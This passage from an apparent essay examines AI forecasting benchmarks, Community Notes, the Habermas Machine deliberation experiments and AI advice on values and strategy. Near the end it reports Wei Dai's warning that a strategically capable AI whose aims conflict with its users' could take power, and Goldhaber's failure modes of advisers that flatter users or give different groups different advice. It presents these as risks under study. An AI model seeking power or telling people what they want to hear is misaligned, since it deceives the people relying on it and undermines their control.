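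If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi became the first AI company to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. On a preliminary table covering only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

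The human benchmark in this comparison is rather weak. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a stake in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, although earlier experiments had shown that teams do better. The Forecasting Research Institute admits that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

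Good Judgment also asks whether the AI systems are really forecasting. On market questions, ForecastBench shows every participant a recent market price, and the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the market and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. None did demonstrably better after correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, beating the market's Brier score by 0.022 and 0.017 respectively. But the superforecasters' figure rests on 57 questions, which 39 people answered once. The claim of parity therefore seems about right for the best system, though a sample this small could easily hide a moderate gap in either direction.

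Dominus also shows how much market prices help. Without them, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 on an index where answering 50% to everything scores 50. With them, the same models scored 68.1, but copying the prices unchanged would have scored about 70.9. These models are weaker than the best systems, but the result is still worrying for early warning of catastrophes, because when a danger is new, there is no crowd estimate yet for a model to start from.

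### Winning tournaments and beating professionals

The Metaculus Cup has attracted more attention than ForecastBench. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and AIs also took second and fifth place. The questions covered topics such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. One man in Texas built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them, the Hindustan Times reports. This suggests either that good forecasting bots are now easy to build or that luck matters a great deal.

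Luck and prompt answering probably both help bots place highly in the Metaculus Cup. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts the number of questions in each Cup at about fifty, which leaves plenty of room for luck, and with hundreds of entrants some are bound to be lucky. The Cup also gives the most points to forecasts that are close to the truth for longest, so a bot that answers every question on time has an advantage over people with limited time. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus' bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But only 54 of the human participants had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and among those the bot also came 33rd. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares Cup results to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen, whose AI came third in the spring.

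FutureEval, another Metaculus competition, is a much better test of whether AI has caught up with the best people. Bots answer the same questions as ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their track records. In spring 2026, both groups answered 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on these 99 did not affect the selection. It then took the median of their forecasts, or an average where the answer was a number.

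For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores to date. The last column of the table converts them with this formula, as if every question had been yes-or-no.

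| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, relative to the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The professionals' lead in the summer was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), but this does not prove that the two sides are equal. In the spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals might have been about 5% better or the bots about 2% better. In the summer, people still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

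A team of all 274 bots did no better, scoring −12.08, presumably because most of them were worse than the top ten and because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Rare, distant and unprecedented events

Typical questions in these tests are how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter and what petrol will cost in April. Skill at such questions may not carry over to forecasting existential catastrophes, and it would be very hard to find out whether it does.

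One problem is that scores barely depend on getting small probabilities right. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1% and a system puts it at 0.1%. By the formula above, this mistake adds (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, to an expected Brier score of 0.0099. A government that trusted the system would underestimate the danger tenfold, yet the error would only begin to show up above chance variation in the average score after about 2,000 independent questions like this one. The logarithmic score in FutureEval penalizes such errors more heavily, but detecting this one would still take about 1,000 questions. Counting how many events happen would take fewer, since 500 events at 1% each should produce about five, and at 0.1% probably none or one. But nobody has 500 comparable chances of extinction to count, and nobody would survive to score a forecast of extinction that came true.

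Methods that win forecasting tournaments can make it even harder to distinguish small risks. Metaculus finds that most winners keep their forecasts between a set minimum and maximum. That is sensible when one overconfident forecast can badly damage a tournament score, but a system with a minimum of 1% gives the same forecast for a danger of 1% and a danger of 0.01%. In Thorstad's table, the value of reducing this century's risk differs by a factor of 100 between those two levels of post-peril risk.

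Testers could score forecasts of less severe events that might precede a catastrophe, such as accidents in high-security laboratories, which are common enough for this purpose. Estimating the chance of extinction from the chance of an accident would still require many further estimates, most of which nobody could check.

The tests also cover short periods. Questions in the Metaculus Cup resolve within four months, and even superforecasters are less accurate the further ahead they forecast. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. It also quotes a forecaster at the startup Mantic who thinks that people still do better than AI over periods of years, though nobody has had time to test this rigorously. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay on Alexander's blog, identifies only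 one good study of 25-year forecasts, which is about human forecasters.

Unprecedented events are even harder to forecast because they have no base rate. De Neufville thinks AI's great advantage is that it can ground almost every part of a forecast in historical rates and detailed analysis, which a person would not have time to do. This advantage must shrink when there is little history to use.

According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, that year, and the essay counts this among their failures. The misses may be bad luck, since AI's abilities tend to rise together and several misses may amount to one. Or perhaps the usual method of starting from a base rate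 and adjusting a little works badly in this field, and forecasters would have done better to trust a theory about what more computing power would achieve. Nobody has an easy fix. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute said that asking an AI to assume fast progress just makes it raise all its estimates about AI, without working out what would follow. If AI is the main source of existential risk, as Forethought believes, then forecasting is least reliable on the subject that matters most for reducing that risk.

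### Forecasts that depend on what people do

Governments mostly need to know how a policy would change a risk. For that they need conditional forecasts, which give the chance of a disaster with the policy and without it. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the essay expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters at conditional forecasting.

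Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Because governments close borders when an epidemic is already bad, many deaths may be more likely if the border closes than if it stays open, even when closing it saves lives. To learn what the closure itself does, a forecaster has to compare cases that are alike in everything else, including how bad the epidemic was to begin with. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast but possible, though expensive, for an AI. At least one company tries something similar, but no study has shown how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing the idea in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

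A published forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose that a pandemic has a 20% chance if the government does nothing and a 2% chance if it prepares, and that the government will prepare only if the published forecast is above 10%. No single forecast can then be right, because any number above 10% makes the true chance 2% and any other number leaves it at 20%. Forecasters can avoid this problem by publishing both conditional forecasts, but only one condition will occur, so nobody can check the other forecast. A government that prepares and then sees no pandemic may also decide that the forecasters were exaggerating. Other forecasts could make conflict more likely. If a trusted system put the chance of an attack at 70%, the threatened country might strike first.

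Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) proposes two tools that would make forecasts more useful for decisions. One of them, "ambient superforecasting", would make a forecast as easy to get as a search result. If a user asked how good British AI will be in two years, the tool would turn this into several precise questions, look up comparable cases, search for other evidence and estimate the probabilities. It would then explain how the precise questions might differ from what the user meant, and could warn of areas where its record was weak.

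"Scenario planning on tap" is a tool for comparing courses of action. The user describes a situation and a proposed intervention, and the tool picks out the main actors. AI models then play these actors in a role-playing game, while another model acts as game master and judges the effects of each move. After hundreds of runs, the user learns how often each outcome occurred and where a small change would have made a large difference.

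Those frequencies are not probabilities, because any bias in the game master affects every run. If it always has governments back down in a crisis, for example, running more games will not correct that. Forethought concedes that nobody can check scenarios about 2030 before 2030, and suggests practising on historical situations. It argues that such a tool could still be worthwhile if it got people to consider more possibilities. That seems right for existential risk. Before anyone suspected the danger to the ozone layer, a list of plausible dangers would have been more useful than a precise estimate for any one of them.

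### Whether anyone acts

Institutions had access to accurate forecasts before AI, and their record of using them is discouraging. In 2003 the Pentagon cancelled a planned market on political events in the Middle East the day after two senators attacked it as betting on terrorism. American intelligence agencies later ran an internal prediction market for about ten years. They closed it in 2020, and such forecasts never became a routine part of their reports for policymakers. The British government started a forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in the same year. Officials from many departments have used it, but there is little public evidence that it changed decisions.

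Google and Ford both set up internal prediction markets in the 2000s. The markets' forecasts were generally more accurate than those of the companies' own experts, but Google still let its first market lapse. One possible reason is that managers might not want a market that lets every employee see that a manager's project will probably be late.

Official analysts can be right and still have little influence. In October 1990, American intelligence analysts correctly predicted that Yugoslavia would probably break up within two years. Their forecast had almost no effect on policy, partly because they also thought outsiders could do little to prevent the breakup.

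Governments act on some forecasts. They evacuate coasts, for example, when meteorologists predict a hurricane. In July 2020 the United Nations released about $5 million for Bangladesh before the worst of that year's floods, because a flood forecast had crossed a threshold the UN had set in advance. Storms and floods are familiar, the warnings concern the next few days, and officials already know what to do, none of which is true of existential risks. But governments could also set thresholds for these risks, for instance by agreeing beforehand to release money for vaccines and masks if the forecast probability of a pandemic gets high enough. Ministers would then find it harder to delay the spending, although they could still dispute the forecast or abolish the rule.

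AI removes cost as an obstacle to using forecasts. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch needs about ten minutes and a few dollars. Decision-makers also find it hard to use a probability on its own, because they need to know why the outcome is likely and what would make it less so. De Neufville thinks AI will remove this obstacle too, by letting them keep asking questions until they understand.

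Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, has already published AI forecasts and the reasoning behind them alongside those of human experts in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). It is unknown whether any official has changed a decision because of these forecasts.

Traders, by contrast, are already acting on AI forecasts. FutureSearch bets on questions where its AI's forecast differs from the odds on Kalshi, a prediction market, and its initial $100,000 grew by 6% between June and September. Traders keep the profit when they act on a good forecast, but a minister deciding whether to stockpile masks has no such reward, and cheaper forecasts don't change that. Forethought recognises a version of this problem, writing that a tool has to serve the interests of a particular person inside an organisation, who must be willing to risk their reputation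 to get it adopted. Such a person may be hard to find for forecasts of existential catastrophe.

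## AI for shared fact-finding and group deliberation

A government that believes a forecast of catastrophe still has to persuade the people who would bear the burden of preventing it. Persuading them is much easier if the public agrees on the basic facts and can find a policy that most people accept. Developers have built AI systems to help with both, and the social network X already runs a fact-checking system that depends on agreement between political opponents.

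### Tools for checking claims

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) includes several tools that would show people what to trust. One of them, "reliability tracking", would compile a track record for every public figure. A language model would check the person's past factual claims against primary sources, their predictions against events, and their promises against what they did. Readers would see a warning next to people with bad records. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, which is cheap if thousands of readers share the result.

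"Provenance tracing" would follow a claim back through its citations to the original data and rate each link, marking down sources that merely cite each other. Goldhaber argues in *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* that AI makes this more practical, because information about a document's origin no longer has to be in a precise format. But errors accumulate, so a program that judges each link correctly 95% of the time will get a whole ten-link chain right only about 60% of the time.

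"Rhetoric highlighting" would underline misleading sentences, such as those that misrepresent a study, as people read. It could also warn writers before they publish. Highlighting is still expensive. With five calls to a language model per sentence, an hour's reading would use about three million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Forethought estimates that this would cost at least one dollar, and possibly hundreds.

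"Community Notes for everything" would extend X's fact-checking system to the whole internet. AI would write short corrections and predict which ones readers of all kinds would find helpful, so a correction could appear before many people had rated it. Forethought estimates that this would cost 1 to 10 cents per tweet-length post. It expects that getting people to adopt and trust all these tools will be harder than building them.

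### How Community Notes works

On X, volunteers write notes that correct a misleading post or add context to it, and other volunteers rate the notes. X chooses which notes to publish with a "bridging algorithm", which favors notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other. If X instead published whatever most raters liked, the larger political camp could publish its own notes and block everyone else's. Meta has also adopted the bridging approach.

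X has made its algorithm public. The core of it predicts the rating that user u will give to note n, from 0 (unhelpful) to 1 (helpful):

r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and i_u is how generously the user rates. The viewpoints of the user and the note are f_u and f_n, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The note's general helpfulness, i_n, is the part of its appeal that viewpoint does not explain.

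The algorithm infers users' viewpoints from their ratings, without being given labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. It searches for the numbers that best fit all the ratings, so users who consistently rate notes in opposite ways get opposite viewpoints. It also penalizes large values, and penalizes i_n more than the viewpoints, so it explains a note's popularity by politics where possible. X's published guide sets the usual threshold for showing a note at an i_n of about 0.4.

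Suppose 80 left-wing users (f_u = −1) and 20 right-wing users (f_u = +1) rate two notes. For simplicity, μ is 0.2, every i_u is 0, and there are no penalties.

| | Left-wing users who find it helpful | Right-wing users who find it helpful | All users | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |

For a left-wing user and note A, the formula gives 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 + (−1)(−0.5) = 1, as it should. Note A gets more votes, but X would publish only note B.

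The Community Notes algorithm measures agreement across political lines rather than accuracy, so a note that it doesn't publish may still be true. Agreement and accuracy often go together, and *Community Notes* (2025) cites research suggesting that, in some fields at least, the notes users rate as helpful also tend to be accurate. But it also cites a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation never won enough agreement to be published. The algorithm therefore seems to be weakest on the questions that divide people most, and would probably be more useful for a danger that hasn't yet become a partisan issue.

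*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found that fewer people engage with false posts and share them once notes appear. There is also some evidence that the algorithm improves the volunteers' work, since *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) found less polarization after X replaced majority rule with it. But collecting ratings takes time, and research from 2024 suggested that notes come too late to affect false posts early on, when they spread fastest. Bots began to write notes on X in 2025, which should save some time, although people still have to approve them. Faster approval will also have to withstand cheating, because *Gaming Consensus* (2026) showed that coordinated accounts can fake agreement between opponents.

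### Could honesty become the best policy?

Forethought expects these tools to do most of their good by changing what people say in the first place. Honesty and dishonesty can each sustain themselves in a society. Where lies are rare, a lie causes outrage and somebody will bother to expose it, so people usually do better by being honest. Where lies are common, liars face few consequences, so people keep lying. Forethought hopes that making claims easier to check could push a society towards honesty at a time when AI is changing how people communicate anyway. In an honest society, people could more easily see who is adding to the risk of catastrophe, and unscrupulous people would find it harder to gain power by manipulating opinion.

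Suppose a speaker gains 10 from a lie that goes unexposed and loses L from one that somebody exposes. On average, the speaker gains by lying if the chance of exposure is below 10/(10 + L). In a society where exposure is a scandal and L is 40, a 20% chance of exposure is enough to deter lying. In a society where people care little about lies and L is only 2, the chance has to be about 83%. If the chance is 50% in both, lying persists only in the second society. Tools that raised the chance to 90% would deter it there too. As lies became rarer in that society, the penalty for them would rise, and people might then stay honest even if checking got worse again.

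The main objection is that many people are not very motivated to find out the truth. If a politician's supporters don't mind being lied to, L is 0, and the politician gains by lying unless exposure is certain. Forethought concedes that most people will not seek out these tools. It hopes that social networks and browsers will build them in, or that experts will use them for everyone, much as meteorologists use satellite data that hardly anyone else looks at. It also expects unreliable speakers to attack the ratings, and perhaps to launch rival tools.

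Forethought's reply to the objection works best where part of the audience loses something by being deceived. Investors, for example, would pay to know which companies' statements they can rely on. The reply is much weaker on issues where voters treat a belief as a sign of loyalty. Sometimes the truth is already easy to find. When Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development, journalists reported it the same month. A reliability tracker would have kept attention on the broken promise for longer, but Anthropic would still have faced the same competition.

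Reliability ratings could discourage useful warnings. If someone correctly gives each of ten dangers a 10% chance of happening, on average nine of them won't happen. A rating based only on whether the dangers happened would make this person look like an alarmist. Avoiding this would require scoring the stated probabilities, as forecasting tournaments do, but most public warnings don't include any.

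### The Habermas Machine

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about what to do. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator on such disagreements. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. It works as follows:

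1. About five participants each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements that the whole group might accept.
3. Another model reads what each participant wrote and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The program holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings. It uses the Schulze method, which chooses the draft that would beat every other draft in a two-way vote, if there is one.
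5. After several such elections, the participants rank the winning drafts themselves and write criticisms of the one that comes top. The machine uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the participants rank those too.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The program counts how people rank the drafts, not how strongly they feel, so nobody gains influence by exaggerating how much they dislike a draft.

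The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. In each group, one randomly chosen member wrote statements and earned a generous bonus for any that the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the person's 56% of the time. These mediators had some training but were not professionals, so a skilled diplomat might well have done better than the machine.

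Taking part also brought people's views closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises it by 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to about one person switching in every five groups. In one set of groups, this modest shift raised the share that were unanimous from 22.8% to 38.6%. In another set, people only read and rated each other's opinions, and their views did not converge.

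Views converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the procedure of private opinions and a shared draft, rather than the AI itself, caused much of the convergence. The AI's advantage is that it takes seconds instead of the several minutes a person needs, and it could in principle read a thousand opinions.

Tessler and colleagues then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Over three weekly sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change.

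### Later evidence and criticism

AI has had less encouraging results in live discussion. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed in groups of three how to divide $7,200 of real money between charities. In the larger of two studies, an AI facilitator joined some of the five-minute text chats but not others. The facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred the chats that included it. They mostly said that it made the discussion more inclusive, although the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal.

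The 2026 study was not a replication of the Habermas Machine experiments, because its AI took part in a conversation instead of running repeated rounds of drafting and voting. But it shows why the comparison group matters. In the 2024 experiments, people in the groups without a mediator could not talk to each other. In 2026 they could, and the groups with the AI reached no measurably greater agreement.

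The facilitators also shifted the share of money going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants trusted the process more in the conditions where this happened. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg had raised a similar worry about the Habermas Machine. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises their argument that people may trust the machine because they think it is objective, without understanding its designers' choices, such as how it ranks statements. Tessler and colleagues had found no sign that slanted statements caused the changes of opinion in their own experiments, but the charity result suggests that designers should check for this in every new system.

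Other critics doubt that deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* studies the idea of democracy built into the Habermas Machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports his view that the machine's training data, target and voting rule all encode an opinion about what deliberation is for. It also reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself never wanted discussion to be organised around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this, writing that a group statement can describe a "settled disagreement" in terms everyone accepts as fair. That seems a good aim for a mediator, but the machine's training rewarded endorsement, and people may endorse a statement because it avoids the difficult part of the question.

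### From an experiment to a decision

The politics of existential risk are much more adversarial than these experiments. The participants in 2024 had no personal stake in the outcome, and no company or party had sent them. In a real debate about limiting AI development, companies with billions of dollars at stake would have reason to influence what people submitted. The Habermas Machine treats submissions as people's real views. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that people who use it repeatedly may learn to manipulate it, and leave open whether they would act in good faith if the stakes were real.

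We also don't know whether the agreement lasted. The 2024 experiments measured views only just before and just after people deliberated, and people may have returned to their earlier opinions within days. No government had promised to act on the results, and no policy followed from them.

Deliberation without AI has sometimes led to real decisions. An Irish citizens' assembly recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. The stakes were high, with powerful organised interests on both sides. But the government had set up the assembly, and the members had spent several weekends listening to experts, a stage that the British experiment left out. In 2015 Taiwan used software called Polis, which groups people by how they vote on one another's statements, to discuss how to regulate Uber, and the government drew on the results.

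Such processes can be very slow. Tessler and colleagues describe how American patients, doctors and advocates took 20 years to redesign the rules for allocating donated kidneys. AI could greatly shorten the reading and drafting, though these may have caused only a small part of the delay. Speed matters most in an emergency. elias-jw argues that people abandon careful methods under pressure because the situation changes before the methods produce an answer. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, Walmart's local managers got food and water into New Orleans two days before the federal government did. A 15-minute process could be used for many more decisions than a citizens' assembly, if officials prepared to use it in advance.

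People's limited attention is another obstacle. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator saves work for organisers, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would allow millions to take part, but someone who sends a representative has less reason to change their mind, so a policy the representatives accepted might be just as unpopular as before.

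### Minority warnings

An AI mediator that is good at finding consensus could increase existential risk if it plays down a warning that only a few people understand. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets warned that the rockets' rubber seals might fail in cold weather. Their managers overruled them and sent NASA a recommendation to launch. The next day the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

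The Habermas Machine did fairly well at representing minorities. They made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements, rising to 36% in the revised ones because the machine took their criticisms into account. But these figures measure how far a statement leans towards a political position, whereas a group that receives a warning about a fact needs to look at the evidence for it. If four people think that a technology has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster and the fifth has evidence that the chance is 20%, the average of about 4% is of little use.

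Tessler and colleagues worry that a statement written to please thousands of people might be bland and uninformative. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, which would make errors easier to find. But a warning from one engineer would have to go through three rounds of summarising, and if each round kept it half the time, it would reach the final statement only one time in eight.

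As safeguards, the machine could state where the group disagrees as well as where it agrees, and let participants correct its predictions of their views. Designers could also change the voting rule. An earlier version of the machine included a rule that considered only the most dissatisfied participant, which would protect a lone expert but give the same power to a crank. Designers could instead publish several statements that represent opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. If 100 people produced five statements, a view shared by 20 of them could get its own statement, though a view held by a single engineer still would not.

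The most useful safeguard for warnings of catastrophe is probably a separate channel that does not depend on how many people agree with them. A mediator could pass any specific claim of serious danger, with its evidence, to experts who have to answer it before the group votes. AI could help identify such claims and find relevant research. Some would be false alarms, and the experts would only have time to investigate a limited number, but their answers would help the group understand what it was voting on.

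## Advice on values and strategy where answers cannot be checked

Forecasts and factual claims eventually turn out to be right or wrong, but advice about what to aim for usually doesn't, even if the adviser's facts are good.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to fund an AI programme, and its AI adviser gives a perfectly accurate forecast. The programme will almost certainly produce medical advances that save 50 million lives over the next thirty years, but it has a 0.2% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. Someone still has to decide whether the benefit justifies the risk.

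People who accept every number in the forecast can still disagree about the programme. If only people alive today count, the risk amounts to 16 million expected deaths, and the programme looks worthwhile. If losing all future generations also counts, and is three times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, the expected loss is equivalent to 64 million deaths, and the programme looks like a mistake. Someone who thinks that no government may risk the lives of people in other countries without their consent would reject it either way.

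The government also needs strategic judgment. A minister might ask how large the programme's budget should be when it matters far more whether other countries would join, or whether waiting two years would make the programme safer. Somebody also has to decide when to stop deliberating, because people are dying for lack of the cures in the meantime.

We won't be able to tell from the outcome who was right, because at a risk of 0.2% the programme would turn out well 499 times in 500, whether or not taking that risk was justified.

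### Why philosophy and strategy might lag behind

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, has warned for several years that AI will be unusually bad at giving advice on values and strategy where answers cannot be checked. In an interview with Forethought, he discussed whether AI systems' wisdom will inevitably lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.

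His argument starts from the observation that current AI systems learn much less from each example than people do, so developers compensate with huge amounts of data or feedback. In mathematics and coding, developers can get feedback quickly and at little expense. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. No program can check how much future generations matter. Events might eventually show whether a thirty-year strategy worked, but they would provide only one result, and it would come thirty years too late.

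Where answers cannot be checked, developers can use human ratings instead. Dai worries that learning to write arguments people like may be easier for a model than making real philosophical progress. AI would then speed up technology, which creates urgent new philosophical problems, and it might even slow philosophy down by filling it with convincing bad arguments.

People could perhaps make the final judgment themselves and have AI supply the objections, the replies to those objections, and so on. But if every argument has three replies, the tenth round alone contains 59,049 replies. Somebody has to choose which to pursue, and Dai points out that philosophers who have read the same literature still reach different conclusions.

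The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, is more optimistic. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, he argues that philosophy mostly needs no experiments, so AI could make progress on it quickly. Dai accepts that this is possible. Adelstein also points out that people can do philosophy even though evolution selected them for having children, not for philosophical ability. Perhaps philosophical competence comes with general intelligence.

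The comparison with evolution suggests that a mind can acquire some philosophical ability without direct training in it, but it doesn't show how much. Human philosophers have general intelligence too, and they still disagree about what we owe to future generations.

### What graders have been able to judge

Experts may be able to judge an argument about a question without knowing the answer. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to test AI. It collects 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique for how central a point it attacked, how successful the attack was, whether its claims were correct and how clear it was.

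One of the texts is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is mistaken because that premise only describes what somebody believes. Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while the AI model Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique is that the second premise introduces the moral claim, because Aunt Dahlia's beliefs include moral ones. The experts rated it between 0.95 and 1.

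Cooper and colleagues then measured how often models ranked two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, with worse mistakes counting more heavily. The best model, GPT-5, had an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Newer and larger models generally did better, which is encouraging for Adelstein's view.

But "thinking", the step-by-step reasoning that has helped AI so much in mathematics and coding, made little difference. In ten comparisons of similar models with and without it, the error was lower with thinking in six, higher in three and the same in one, and most of the differences were small. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this ability mainly on questions with easily checked answers, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. That is roughly what one would expect from Dai's argument. The models are now more than a year old, though, and Emery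 Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so the test partly measures agreement with her.

*MoReBench* (2025) tests models' moral reasoning on 1,000 cases using 23,018 criteria written by experts, such as whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations and explains how they interact. Strong models scored only about 60–75%. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that these scores understate the models' ability. They asked three leading models to write criteria for 100 of the cases, and the models' lists covered 83.6–89.0% of what was in the experts' lists. They also found that 44% of the experts' criteria were more specific than the benchmark's instructions allowed. After AI models rewrote those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

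The rewritten test may have become too easy, since Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, about the same as the leading models. AI models also graded the answers, and Zhu and Lazar note that nobody knows how people would score on the same task. More importantly, listing considerations is easier than weighing them. An adviser on the risky programme could satisfy most such criteria by mentioning the cures, the deaths, future generations and consent, and explaining how they conflict, whether or not it recommended the programme. Zhu and Lazar also cite research in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%.

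In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), philosophers rated answers without knowing whether an AI or a human expert had written them. They gave the AI higher marks for rigour (4.4 against 3.9) and even for originality (3.8 against 3.6), which philosophers interviewed for the study had called uniquely human. These ratings are good evidence that AI can write philosophy that philosophers respect, but they can't show that its conclusions are true, because the philosophers had no more access to the right answers than the AI did.

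None of these experiments tests long-range strategy. Researchers can test strategy in games, but games provide fast feedback, which real long-range strategy lacks.

### Strategic competence as a way to a pause

In February 2026 Dai proposed making AI better at strategy. He had earlier hoped to make it better at philosophy, but had come to think this might be too hard. He mainly means the highest-level decisions, such as whether humanity should build superintelligence now. Companies will improve AI's planning of concrete tasks anyway, because they can sell that ability. Like philosophy, high-level strategy provides little feedback, but Dai thinks it may be easier because people have a clearer idea of the goal and because it builds on smaller strategic problems that are easier to train on.

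Dai suggests that a strategically competent AI might realise that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, is too dangerous because the AI isn't good enough at controlling those successors, or at philosophy or strategy. It could then help people bring about a worldwide pause through advice, argument and planning. People would deliberately develop the AI's strategic ability and work with it, whereas others had suggested that AIs should simply refuse to do such research.

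Dai warns that this could backfire. If the AI's aims conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve, better strategy would make it easier for the AI to take power. He therefore intends his proposal for people who are fairly confident about the aims of near-human-level AI but worried about what comes after.

Another problem is that many people have already reached the conclusion Dai hopes AI will reach. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but they lacked a way to make everyone slow down together. An AI that repeated their warning would add little unless governments trusted it more than they trust the employees, or it found an agreement that people had missed. Dai acknowledges that leaders may not think to ask an AI such questions and may have no good way to tell whether its answers are reliable.

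Ben Goldhaber imagines AI advisers that people consult and that deserve their trust because they reason honestly and reliably. The advisers would also share enough common ground for people to trust the reasoning of each other's advisers. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion (very rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI's abilities) really is dangerous, these advisers would all warn against it, and humanity could coordinate around the warning.

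He lists several ways this could fail. Developers might train their models not to voice concerns about AI development. An adviser might tell its users what they want to hear rather than serve their long-term interests as a good doctor would. Advisers could also give different groups different advice, so that some groups hold back while others race ahead.

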